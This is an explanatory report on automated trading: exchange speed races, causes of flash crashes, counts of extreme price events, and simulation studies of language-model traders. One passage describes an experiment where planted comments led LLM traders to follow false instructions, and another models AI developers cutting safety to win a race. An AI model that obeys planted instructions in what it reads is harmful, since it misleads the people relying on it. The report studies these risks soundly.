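Slowing an exchange may do little for some investors and may harm others. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a model by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange widens the spread only if news is frequent compared with ordinary investors' orders. Slowing the exchange might therefore do little for investors in a share with little news and many such orders. In another model the paper cites, a delay on one exchange concentrates informed traders on a faster one, so a reform that helps the first exchange may harm investors on the second.

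Exchanges have mostly tried or proposed speed bumps, which are deliberate delays. An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that would take an existing offer but lets cancellations through at once, giving the market maker a head start. The Chicago Stock Exchange, a very small competitor, proposed one in 2017, and larger exchanges opposed it. The NYSE Group then bought the exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018. IEX, a new exchange approved in 2016, and BYX, an existing one with a small market share, adopted designs that addressed only part of the problem.

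Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, attribute the large exchanges' reluctance to how they make money. Competition has pushed the average American trading fee down to $0.0001 a share for each side of a trade. But each exchange has a monopoly on speed at its own site, because only Nasdaq, for example, can rent out space beside Nasdaq's servers. American exchanges earned an estimated $675 million to $790 million from fast data and server space in 2015, several times their income from trading fees.

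In their model, an exchange that adopted batch auctions alone would win the market and could charge a higher fee. But rivals would copy it, fees would fall back to zero, and nobody would buy speed any more. Suppose an exchange earns $100 million a year from selling speed and gives next year's dollar a weight of 0.9. Keeping that income forever is worth $1 billion. If batch auctions would bring in $800 million a year until rivals copied them, and copying took six months, the exchange would earn only $400 million by switching. The exchanges can therefore all keep continuous trading for the same reason that the petrol stations could keep charging $1.50. In this model, cooperation among the exchanges sustains the arms race among their customers.

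If a regulator forbade copying for 18 months, the exchange in the example would gain about $1.16 billion and switch to batch auctions. Budish, Lee and Shim estimate that a protected period of one or two years might be enough in practice, so a regulator would not have to impose batch auctions on everyone. The Chicago proposal fits their theory, because it came from an exchange with little speed income to lose. But a single case is weak support, and high legal costs may also have discouraged other exchanges.

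### Does the comparison with AI hold?

The payoff table is the best argument for comparing AI races to the race for trading speed. A company that trains a better AI model may take its rivals' customers, and a government with better AI may gain a military advantage. If the rivals match the investment, they have all spent the money and nobody is ahead. They may all understand this and still be unable to stop alone. Such a race can also continue after the gains in performance become tiny, as it did in trading, where firms that once competed over milliseconds went on to compete over microseconds.

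But the prize in the table is fixed. That is reasonable for trading, where being three milliseconds faster adds very little to the economy because information about companies changes far more slowly than that. AI investment can produce useful products, so the total prize may grow as the racers spend. If buying speed had raised the total prize from $10 million to $20 million, each firm would have made $7 million by racing and only $5 million by holding back. With any total above $16 million, both firms would prefer to race. In that case, wasted money is not a sufficient reason to slow AI development, and the argument for slowing it has to rest on the danger to the racers or to other people.

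Losing also matters much less in trading. A firm that loses a £2 race gets another chance within about a minute, and the firms that win most often also lose most often. A government that expects its rival's AI to give a permanent military advantage may accept large risks to avoid losing once, and the threat of later retaliation cannot restrain it if it expects no later rounds. AI companies may be more like trading firms, because they release new models repeatedly, but a company that falls behind can lose its investors and staff as well as one round of sales.

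The comparison also depends on whether a lead grows. In trading, physics limits how far anyone can get ahead. Light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel between Chicago and New York, or 8 for the round trip, and by 2013 the best links took 8.5. Spread Networks' expensive lead lasted about three years. AI has no known limit of that kind, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could use a small lead to build a larger one. Rivals can also shrink a lead by copying methods and hiring away staff. Researchers cannot tell from the trading record which effect is stronger, because trading faster does not help a firm develop faster links.

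Haste may also reduce safety. The 2013 draft points out that checking code for errors takes time, so a speed race encourages firms to write less robust programs, but it does not measure the effect. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this trade-off for AI as a one-round race. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

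Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *g*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a little less than *s* − *g*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *g* to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the follower prefers to overtake whenever *s* exceeds *g*/*e*. To stay in front, the leader can choose a safety level of at most *g*/*e*, or 1 if *g*/*e* is larger than 1.

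| Leader's advantage *g* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Races are most dangerous when they are close, and trading races are extremely close. But a trading firm still has good reason to be careful, because it loses very little when a rival wins a race (in the model's terms, *e* is tiny). A firm that skips a check to save microseconds risks a loss like Knight Capital's $460 million to win races worth £2 each. An AI developer that believes the next system will settle the contest has a much higher *e* and more reason to take chances, so the survival of trading firms is poor evidence that AI developers will be careful. However, the model may overestimate the danger, since it leaves out customers who prefer safe products and regulators who punish unsafe ones.

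In the model, knowing more about rivals can have the opposite effect from the one it had at the petrol stations. Seeing a rival's price quickly made restraint easier for stations to maintain, because they could punish undercutting at once. A race with a single decisive round allows no later punishment, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that teams who know more about one another's capabilities may take more risk. Whether rivals should share information about their progress therefore depends partly on whether they expect to compete again.

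Batch auctions reduce what a trader gains from a small lead. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could have a similar effect by lowering *e*. In the table, reducing *e* from 1 to 0.2 raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to complete safety, with no change in anyone's capability. However, an exchange can impose a new rule on all its traders, and it sees every message they send. A government has some of that power over the AI companies in its own country. Rival governments have no authority above them and would need a way to check that the others were keeping the agreement.

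Exchanges and regulators have the power to change the rules of trading, but they have not ended the race for speed. The large exchanges profit from it, and regulators have mostly left the matter to them. Governments that want their own companies to lead in AI have a similar conflict of interest. A more hopeful explanation for the inaction in markets is that latency arbitrage costs an ordinary investor very little, so few people demand a remedy. If the public came to see an AI race as a serious danger, governments would face much more pressure to act than exchanges have.

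## Speed or similar strategies: what causes the instability

Speed may cause crashes in automated markets, because programs can push a price a long way before anyone else has time to step in. Another explanation is correlated strategies, which are rules that make separate traders act the same way at the same time. Slowing trade down should prevent crashes if speed is the main cause, but if similarity is the main cause, a slow market can crash too, and regulators need to know how many firms rely on the same rules.

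### How similarity and speed affect a fall

Similar strategies raise the feedback factor, the λ*k* of the flash-crash model. In a market of 100 traders, suppose each either sells or buys 100 contracts whenever the price falls by a point. As in the earlier example, net sales of 1,000 contracts lower the price by 0.1 point, and an outside sale first lowers the price by one point.

| Traders who sell | Traders who buy | Feedback factor | Total fall in points |
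|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | −0.5 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | no limit |

Similarity among trading algorithms is dangerous when the rule they share adds to price movements. Algorithms that all bought when the price fell would be just as uniform as algorithms that all sold, but they would make the market steadier.

Speed affects how far the price falls before outside buyers step in. With a feedback factor of 0.9, a one-point fall becomes a ten-point fall if nobody intervenes. Suppose outside buyers need ten minutes to notice the fall and find the money. If each round of selling takes five minutes, the price has dropped 2.7 points when they arrive. If each round takes one second, it has dropped almost the full ten. With a factor of 0.5, speed makes little difference, since the price drops 1.75 points in the slow market and 2 in the fast one. Speed therefore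 does most harm among traders who already act alike. It can also help, because fast programs can start buying sooner.

### Two crises at a slower pace

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 per cent, its largest one-day percentage fall. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a rule that limits losses by selling as prices fall. Computers calculated the sales, but people carried out most of them on an exchange floor.

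In one simple version, the managers of a $100 million fund want to keep its value from falling below $80 million. They hold shares worth four times the difference between the fund's value and $80 million, which is $80 million in shares at first. If share prices fall by 5 per cent, the shares are worth $76 million, the fund is worth $96 million and the difference is $16 million. The managers may now hold only $64 million in shares, so they have to sell $12 million. This is a reasonable precaution for one fund, but if funds worth $60 billion all follow the rule, they must sell $7.2 billion of shares after a 5 per cent fall, which pushes prices down again.

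Buyers had all day to step in, yet the Dow took more than a year to return to its pre-crash level. Portfolio insurance cannot be the whole explanation, however, because share prices also fell steeply that month in countries where few funds used it.

In the week of 6 August 2007, some hedge funds that chose shares by statistical rules suffered unprecedented losses. Each fund bought shares it expected to do well and sold borrowed shares it expected to do badly, in roughly equal amounts, so that market-wide movements would cancel out. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that the losses began when one or more large portfolios of this type were sold off rapidly, perhaps because a lender had demanded more collateral.

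Closing such a portfolio means selling the favoured shares and buying back the borrowed ones. Any fund with a similar portfolio then loses on both sides. A fund with $10 million of its own money might hold $40 million of favoured shares and have sold $40 million of borrowed ones. If the favoured shares fall by 2 per cent and the others rise by 2 per cent, the fund loses $1.6 million, or 16 per cent of its money. To restore the old ratio of four to one on each side, it has to sell $5.6 million of its favoured shares and buy back $7.2 million of the others, which hurts the next fund in the same way.

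In a later study, Khandani and Lo (2011) date the sales to two periods, 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and the start of trading until 1 pm on 6 August. They also infer that market makers temporarily withdrew money starting on 8 August. Their evidence comes largely from simulated portfolios, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the losses spread because the funds had similar holdings, even though the crisis took days.

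These two episodes can be set beside three that appeared earlier.

| | Many traders with similar rules | One large seller |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, mostly programs | 6 May 2010: the E-mini fell by over 5 per cent and recovered in about 20 minutes | 2 May 2022: Swedish shares fell by about 8 per cent and soon recovered most of the loss |
| Slower, or mostly people | 19 October 1987: shares fell by 22.6 per cent and took over a year to recover; August 2007: funds lost heavily for several days | 22 October 1987: S&P 500 futures fell by 22 per cent and recovered within minutes |

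The crash of 2010 is an example of instability involving similar strategies, because high-frequency traders had similar limits on their holdings and many market makers' programs stopped trading at about the same time. The crash also involved one large seller.

Prices fell sharply in all four cells, so a crash requires neither fast programs nor a shared rule. The declines lasted longest in the slower cases with shared rules. A single seller eventually finishes, and buyers can see that little else has changed, but when many funds follow the same rule, each sale gives the others a reason to sell. This suggests that a shared rule for selling in a falling market is more dangerous than speed, and that speed mainly reduces the chance to interrupt the selling.

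Five cases are weak support for that conclusion, and something went wrong in all of them. Traders often act alike and fast without causing a crash, as in London's speed races. A better test needs data from ordinary days as well as bad ones.

### Similar programs in currency markets

*Rise of the Machines*, by Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, studies trading between banks in euros, dollars and yen in 2006 and 2007. Its data come from the trading platform EBS, which recorded whether a person or a computer posted each offer and whether a person or a computer accepted it. Computer trading began on EBS in 2003. By the end of 2007, computers took part in nearly 60 per cent of euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading and about 80 per cent of euro-yen trading.

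The firms kept their strategies secret, so the researchers measured similarity indirectly. If every computer wants to buy at the same moment, none of them can buy from another computer. Programs with similar strategies should therefore trade with one another less often than chance would predict. Write HH for the volume of trade between people and CC for the volume between computers. HC is the volume in which a computer accepts a person's offer, and CH is the volume in which a person accepts a computer's. If traders meet at random,

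R = (HC × CH)/(HH × CC) = 1

Suppose computers post 30 per cent of the offers and send 40 per cent of the orders that accept one. If orders were matched at random, computers would be on both sides of 12 per cent of trading. If they traded with one another only half that much and the other volumes stayed the same, R would be 2. Chaboud and colleagues found that R was above 1 on average for all three currency pairs, and every day for the euro-dollar pair. Computers might also trade less with one another because they cancel outdated offers quickly, so an R above 1 is suggestive but not conclusive.

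More similar trading did not increase volatility, the size of ordinary price movements. In the raw data, algorithmic trading and volatility rose together slightly, but volatile days may attract more programs. The researchers therefore estimated the effect using the share of trading floors equipped for algorithmic trading, which takes months to change and so cannot respond to one day's volatility. Measured this way, more algorithmic trading went with lower volatility, although most of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. A typical monthly rise in the computers' share of trading would have lowered annual volatility in the euro-dollar exchange rate from about 6.8 to 6.7 per cent.

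This may be because many of the programs corrected prices. If a euro costs $1.25 and a dollar costs 120 yen, a euro should cost 150 yen. When it costs 151, a trader can profit by selling euros for yen, yen for dollars and dollars for euros, which brings the three prices back into line. In a later draft covering 2003 to 2007, Chaboud and colleagues (2013) found that such gaps were rarer when the programs' strategies were more alike, and found no significant link between similarity and excess volatility.

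The data look much worse on 16 August 2007, when the yen rose sharply against the dollar at about 6 am and again at noon, New York time. Both times, computers as a group were selling dollars aggressively, mostly to people. People were initiating more trades than computers, but their purchases and sales nearly cancelled out. After noon, people began buying dollars, which partly reversed the yen's rise. Many observers thought that investors who had borrowed yen cheaply to invest elsewhere were rushing to repay their loans. The same type of rush had lifted the yen by about 7 per cent in one day in October 1998, before EBS allowed any computer trading.

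Chaboud and colleagues (2014) write in the abstract of their published article that similar strategies did not harm the market, "at least not on average". They were right to add the qualification, because an average over several years can look good even if the same programs cause great damage on one day.

### The correlation floor

Banks and funds have begun to use large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text. An owner can instruct an LLM in words to trade. A few companies supply most of the leading models, so many firms may rely on similar ones. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) shows why adding more traders may not dilute a tendency they share.

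They split each trader's action into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. The remainder may be a response to recent price trends, analysts' opinions or anything else. Let σ² be the variance of one trader's remainder, ρ the average correlation between two traders' remainders and *N* the number of traders. The variance of the average remainder combines *N* individual variances of σ² with *N*(*N* − 1) shared terms of ρσ², all divided by *N*², which comes to

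variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as traders join, but the second, ρσ², doesn't depend on the number of traders, so it sets a floor on the variance. Ross and colleagues estimate a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, so ρ is about 0.48.

| Number of traders | Variance of the average | Variance if traders were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
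| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

Even an unlimited number of these traders would be no steadier together than about two independent ones.

The estimates come from an experiment in which seven LLMs each responded to 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between price and true value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged five answers per model and scenario, removed the part that the price gap explained, and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models. What was left was more strongly correlated in pairs with higher scores on general tests of ability. Coming from the same company made no significant difference, so buying models from several suppliers may protect the market less than it appears to.

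The link with ability is less certain than the formula. The 21 pairs reuse the same seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 separate observations. A higher correlation also does not necessarily raise the floor. If ρ doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while σ² halves from 0.04 to 0.02, the floor stays at 0.012. More capable models may well have a smaller σ², and the experiment does not establish how the floor changes with ability.

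Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Copies of one LLM traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. When the LLMs had sound information, prices followed the true value more closely as the LLMs' share of the market grew. With only LLMs trading, the average gap between price and true value was about 1.3 to 2.1 points, depending on the model. The model that traded most aggressively on mispricing did best.

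In another version, every LLM received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. As the LLMs' share grew, the market became less accurate. With only LLMs trading, the average error was five to seven times the baseline. All three models had always traded in the right direction when the comments were harmless, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 now did so only 42 per cent of the time.

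The false comments also told the LLMs to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures obedience to planted instructions. Each run used a single family of models, so the experiment does not test whether a mixture would have resisted better. It does show that the same traders can steady or destabilise a market depending on the information they share, which is consistent with the feedback table.

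### Whether language models herd

Herding means copying others instead of acting on one's own information. In experiments at the US Federal Reserve, LLMs herded less than people. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an earlier study of 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with four LLMs. The asset was worth either 0 or 100. Traders acted in turn, and each saw the earlier trades and a private signal that was right 70 per cent of the time.

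Depending on the version of the game, the LLMs followed their own signals in 61 or 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 or 51 per cent for the professionals. They traded the same way whatever their signal in at most 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for people. When the LLMs did this, they traded against the crowd.

This is consistent with the correlation floor, because traders can act alike without copying one another. Suppose 11 traders each follow a signal that is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If the signals are independent, most of the traders will be wrong about 8 per cent of the time. If all 11 receive the same signal, they will all be wrong 30 per cent of the time, even though nobody has copied anyone. Hansen and Lee gave each trader separate information, while Ross and colleagues gave every trader the same false comments. Firms that buy the same news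 service and use similar models may be closer to the case of a shared signal.

The LLMs' independence came partly from failing to use what earlier trades revealed. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, they worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone. When Hansen and Lee told them that following the crowd was the best choice, they herded much more often. In the version where herding had never occurred, it rose to 47 per cent of decisions. A firm that tunes its models for profit might therefore bring herding back.

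Shared habits from training can also produce shared mistakes. When the experimenters used red for good news and green for bad, one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, traded the wrong way every time. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected, so better models may avoid some of these errors.

A mixture of models is an obvious remedy for similarity, but it does not always work. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 LLMs in a market where six traders forecast the price of an asset worth 60. Their forecasts determine the price:

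price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

Here 3 is the asset's regular payment and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 per cent. In markets where every trader used the same model, five of the 15 models formed bubbles, with prices at least five times the true value. Three kept the price at or very near 60, and the other seven did neither. Human traders had formed bubbles in five out of six markets.

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models together. Only two of them formed bubbles on their own, yet bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs. This happens because even a trader who knows the true value has to predict what the others will forecast. If five traders keep forecasting 200 and the sixth forecasts the true value of 60, the price is about 171, and the sixth trader earns nothing because its forecast is too far from the price.

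GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash priced the asset correctly when they traded only with copies of themselves, but each began following the trend when it joined five traders that formed bubbles. Gemini-3-Flash earned more by predicting the others' behaviour and made the bubbles sharper, while GPT-5 Mini earned less and made them slower. Profit-seeking can therefore make different programs behave more alike, so a regulator who counts the models in use may overestimate how diverse their behaviour is.

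The game probably exaggerates the danger, because it rewards accurate forecasts and gives a sceptic no way to profit by selling an overpriced asset. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), six older LLMs could buy and sell. One of three mixed markets formed a bubble, with a lower peak than in the average human market, and prices in the other two stayed near the true value. The LLMs' strategies also varied less than people's. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that LLM traders expected recent price movements to continue, and that changing their instructions could enlarge or shrink bubbles. Firms with the same model might therefore behave differently if their instructions differ, and firms with different models might behave alike if they copied the same instructions.

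Copies of a single model can also disagree. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares LLMs with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error and keep a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. Thirty investors decide whether to withdraw from a fund with 50 shares. Withdrawing pays 1. Staying pays more if the economy is strong, but less if others withdraw, because the fund has to sell assets at a loss to repay them. When the economy's strength is a middling 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if everyone stays and about 0.79 if all the others leave. Both a calm outcome and a run on the fund can therefore be self-sustaining.

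The Q-learning programs all settled on the same choice. The LLMs were copies of one model with the same instructions, but they made different predictions about what the others would do, and only some of them withdrew. Giving each LLM slightly different private information made their behaviour more consistent, because it led them to make similar predictions about one another.

The results changed when the fund could fail completely, even though the expected payment stayed the same. The LLMs behaved much as before, but the Q-learning programs withdrew together far too often. Because these programs coordinated well, the fund was more fragile. After a rare loss, a Q-learning program lowers its estimate of what it would earn by staying. It then withdraws, so it collects little of the evidence that could correct the estimate.

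### The missing evidence from live markets

All of these experiments with LLMs are simulations. In each, behaviour depends heavily on the model, the instructions and the information that traders share, so it is risky to apply any one result to a real exchange. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on LLM traders and found no study that records coordination across firms in a live market. The evidence on herding it reviewed is mixed. In one of the studies, *Fin-Bias*, models largely copied whatever analyst's rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. Some LLMs have traded real money in public contests, but none of the studies in the survey applies standard measures of herding to live trading by LLMs.

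In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study the problem. The project will compare LLMs with rule-based programs as managers of investment portfolios. It will examine how the LLMs interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike.

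Project Logos will also use a simulated market, so it cannot measure how similar real firms' programs already are. Measuring this would require trading records from many firms at once, along with the models and instructions behind the trades. Regulators could start by demanding such records from firms that trade with LLMs, as British regulators did with the London Stock Exchange.

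## How often extreme price events happen

A list of famous crashes includes only severe failures, so it cannot show how often automated markets fail. Calculating a failure rate requires counting small events too and dividing by a denominator. Researchers have made several counts that include small events, but they disagree about what causes them.

### The first large count

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for very fast movements. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up and fell by more than 0.8 per cent in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same movement upwards. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 every trading day. About ten times as many lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000 milliseconds.

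Johnson and colleagues argue that the market behaves differently at speeds too fast for people to react. The sizes of events lasting longer than a second followed a power law, in which each doubling in size makes events rarer by the same factor. The pattern broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that the king is in danger. They therefore suggest that people still influence the slower events, while programs alone produce the faster ones.

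Their explanation is crowding. In their model, *N* traders watch whether each of the last *m* price movements was up or down. Each trader has a few strategies, follows whichever has worked best lately and stays out if none has worked well. The market contains about 2ᵐ⁺¹ different strategies. With 100 traders and *m* = 9, there are 1,024 strategies, so traders rarely share one. With *m* = 3, there are only 16, so about six traders share each strategy and buy or sell together. Price swings then grow in proportion to *N* instead of its square root, so quadrupling the number of traders makes swings four times as large instead of twice as large.

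The fastest programs have to be simple, which in the model means a small *m*, so the need for speed makes their strategies more alike. In the University of Miami's announcement of the published study, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson called the resulting crowd a "cyber mob". But Johnson and colleagues did not observe anyone's strategy. The break in the pattern suggests that short and long events differ, but it doesn't show why. A single large order that an exchange fills within milliseconds would also produce a short event.

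### One order or many programs

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, trace most of the events to intermarket sweep orders. American shares trade on many exchanges, and a rule protects the best price on each. A seller must take the best bids on other exchanges before selling at a lower price, but may ignore lower bids on those exchanges. An intermarket sweep order lets a trader who has met this requirement sell the remaining shares immediately on one exchange.

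Suppose exchange A has bids for 200 shares at $10.00 and for 100 at each cent from $9.99 down to $9.90. Exchange B has bids for 100 shares at $10.00 and 5,000 at $9.99. A trader sells 100 shares on B and sends A a sweep order to sell 1,200 more. The price on A falls by 1 per cent in ten steps, although buyers on B are still bidding $9.99. A single seller can therefore cause a fall that meets the definition of a crash.

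Golub and colleagues examined the 5,140 crashes and spikes of September to November 2008 and May 2010, over a quarter of all those recorded from 2006 to 2011. Sweep orders started about 68 per cent of them, exchanges' automatic forwarding of ordinary orders started under 5 per cent, and the other 27.5 per cent fitted neither category. Johnson and colleagues had doubted that regulation was to blame, because crashes and spikes were about equally common. This is a good reason not to blame a rule that applies only to falling prices, but the price-protection rule applies equally to buyers and sellers. Golub and colleagues still suspect HFTs, since ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders, but their data do not identify the traders.

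*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) also links many extreme price events in S&P 500 shares in 2007 and 2008 to single orders. In 40 per cent of crashes and 45 per cent of spikes, one jump in the best quote was enough to meet the 0.8 per cent threshold. Braun and colleagues attribute these jumps to large market orders, which a person could have sent. However, their data were accurate only to the second, and several orders may have contributed to the remaining events.

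In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) put more weight on thin order books. They studied 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 100 in 2021. Spreads widened before the events began, and the largest jumps tended to follow relatively little trading. In the flash-crash formula, such events have a high λ and may need no feedback. Cancelled offers probably thinned the books, but without full order-book data, Henrichs and colleagues could not tell whether programs had cancelled in response to one another.

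### When high-frequency traders help

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) used Nasdaq data that record whether a high-frequency trader (HFT) was on either side of each trade. *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (Sokolov, 2017) includes a detailed version of this joint study. It covers 45.2 million ten-second intervals for 40 large shares in 2008 and 2009, and defines the largest 0.1 per cent of price movements as extreme. The average extreme movement was 0.48 per cent, about 17 times the usual one. HFTs' response depended on how many shares were moving.

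| Shares with extreme movements in the same ten seconds | HFTs' average net trading per share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,295 shares against the movement |
| 2 | About zero |
| 3 | 389 shares with the movement |
| 11 or more | 1,684 shares with the movement |

HFTs steadied prices when a single share moved but added to the pressure on prices when several moved together. Risk limits are a likely reason, because positions in many shares can all lose money at once. Sokolov estimates that HFTs' potential loss over the next ten seconds rose from $936 when one share was moving to over $5,000 when more than ten were.

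The length of the interval may matter too. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied movements within 1.5 seconds in 74 Nasdaq shares and found that HFTs made them worse. A ten-second total could hide this if HFTs sold in the first second of a fall and bought in the next nine. Sokolov checked second by second for the reverse pattern, in which HFTs buy early in a fall and sell later, and did not find it. But because the exact start of a movement is hard to pinpoint, Sokolov could not rule out a few milliseconds of selling at the beginning. In *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025) found no evidence that HFTs trigger extreme shocks, but again found that they add to them. Desagre and colleagues warn that the method of identifying a shock is critical.

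The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, studied extreme price movements in FTSE 350 shares from January 2014 to June 2015. It found in a research note that firms trading mainly for clients, rather than high-frequency traders (HFTs), appeared to drive these movements on average. Some of these firms use technology similar to that of HFTs.

### From a count to a rate

The average of 14 events a day is for the whole American market, and few days were close to it. Golub and colleagues' data include 2,919 events in October 2008, or about 127 a day. Outside the four months they studied, the average was about 11.

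Braun and colleagues found 5,529 events in 478 companies over two years, or about six per company per year. Morgan Stanley alone had 717, while companies selling everyday consumer goods averaged fewer than two a year.

None of these studies gives the total number of trades in its shares, so any rate per million trades is a rough estimate. The 40 large shares in Sokolov's data averaged about 18 trades every ten seconds on Nasdaq, or 41,000 a day. With six events a year, such a share would have 0.6 events per million trades. A share with 1,000 trades a day and the same number of events would have 24 per million.

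| Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|
| Trading days, whole market, 2006 to early 2011 | 14 events a day |
| Trading days, whole market, October 2008 | 127 events a day |
| Years, average S&P 500 share, 2007–2008 | 6 events a year |
| Million trades, very busy share | 0.6 events |
| Million trades, quiet share | 24 events |
| Million seconds of trading, average S&P 500 share | At most 2 seconds of crashes and spikes |

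A regulator responsible for the whole market has to worry about the daily total of extreme price events, but an investor who trades one share a few times a year will probably never trade during one. The rate per trade can also mislead, because it falls when programs split the same orders into smaller trades, even though this makes no one safer.

The definition also affects the count. American share prices usually move in steps of one cent, so ten downward steps always amount to a fall of more than 0.8 per cent for a share priced below $12.50, while a $200 share has to fall by more than $1.60 to pass the same threshold. Some bank shares became very cheap in late 2008, which may have inflated their counts. The 45,200 extreme movements in Sokolov's data don't measure how dangerous the market was, because they were defined as the largest 0.1 per cent of movements, and that definition would select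 the same proportion in the calmest market.

The frequency of these events also shows no simple trend. Henrichs and colleagues found 526 events in 2014 (5.3 per share) and 1,461 in 2021 (14.6 per share). But 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on 28 January, when a rush of buying squeezed investors who had bet against certain companies. Without those events, the 2021 rate drops to 10.2 per share.

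Vivid examples make extreme price events seem larger than they typically are. Johnson and colleagues give the examples of a 14 per cent fall and a 26 per cent rise, each within 25 milliseconds. The average crash in Braun and colleagues' data was 1.4 per cent, and only about one in 90 exceeded 5 per cent. Looking only at crashes can also make HFTs seem more responsible for them than they are. In Sokolov's data, HFTs took part in 79 per cent of trades during extreme movements, compared with 87 per cent in the full sample.

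### Recovery and damage

Many extreme price movements did not reverse. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of events had almost fully reversed after a single trade, but fewer than 40 per cent reversed completely within 100 trades. About 30 per cent had reversed by less than a fifth. Over half an hour, 40 per cent of the extreme movements in Sokolov's data reversed by more than two-thirds, and 46 per cent by less than one-third.

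A price should fall and stay down after bad news, so a lasting fall isn't necessarily damage. Even a complete recovery doesn't compensate people who sold at the bottom. The average event in Golub and colleagues' data involved about 14,400 shares and a price movement of 2.45 per cent. If a $50 share fell by that much at an even pace while 14,400 shares changed hands, the sellers would receive about $8,800 less than at the starting price.

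At 3,600 events a year, such losses would total about $32 million, less than 1 per cent of the $5 billion a year that Aquilina and colleagues estimate for latency arbitrage worldwide. The $32 million leaves out the cost to people who trade soon after an event. Golub and colleagues found that the gap between the best bid and ask on any exchange averaged 0.24 per cent in the minute before an event and 0.58 per cent in the minute after.

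### Markets before automation

Human traders also produced sudden, unexplained falls. On 28 May 1962, when people handled the orders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 5.7 per cent. The ticker, which printed prices for investors elsewhere, ran far behind. The Dow rose sharply the next day and had regained the whole loss by 31 May. The SEC investigated but could not identify the trigger. The Dow closed further down than on 6 May 2010, when it ended the day about 3 per cent lower, but it took days instead of minutes to recover.

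A search for ultrafast events would have missed the 1962 price fall. A floor specialist who filled a large sell order at a much lower price might have recorded one trade rather than ten in 1.5 seconds. Automation was therefore bound to increase the number of ultrafast events, whether or not sudden price movements became more common.

Price jumps measured over one minute allow a fairer comparison than faster events. Braun and colleagues cite research on such jumps in American shares from 2001 to 2013, when automation grew greatly. The monthly number of jumps fell only slightly, but simultaneous jumps in many shares became more important.

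The evidence about ordinary days is better because the New York Stock Exchange introduced a change to some shares before others in early 2003. It automated updates to the best published prices, which specialists had been making by hand, so trading programs got faster information about those shares first. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld use this timetable to separate the effect of algorithms from other changes in the market. They find that spreads narrowed, especially for large companies, and that market makers lost less to better-informed traders.

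When rain disrupts the microwave links between Chicago and New York, the fastest traders temporarily lose their advantage. Sokolov found that liquidity improved and volatility fell during these disruptions. Investors can therefore benefit from automation in general but still lose when some programs are much faster than others.

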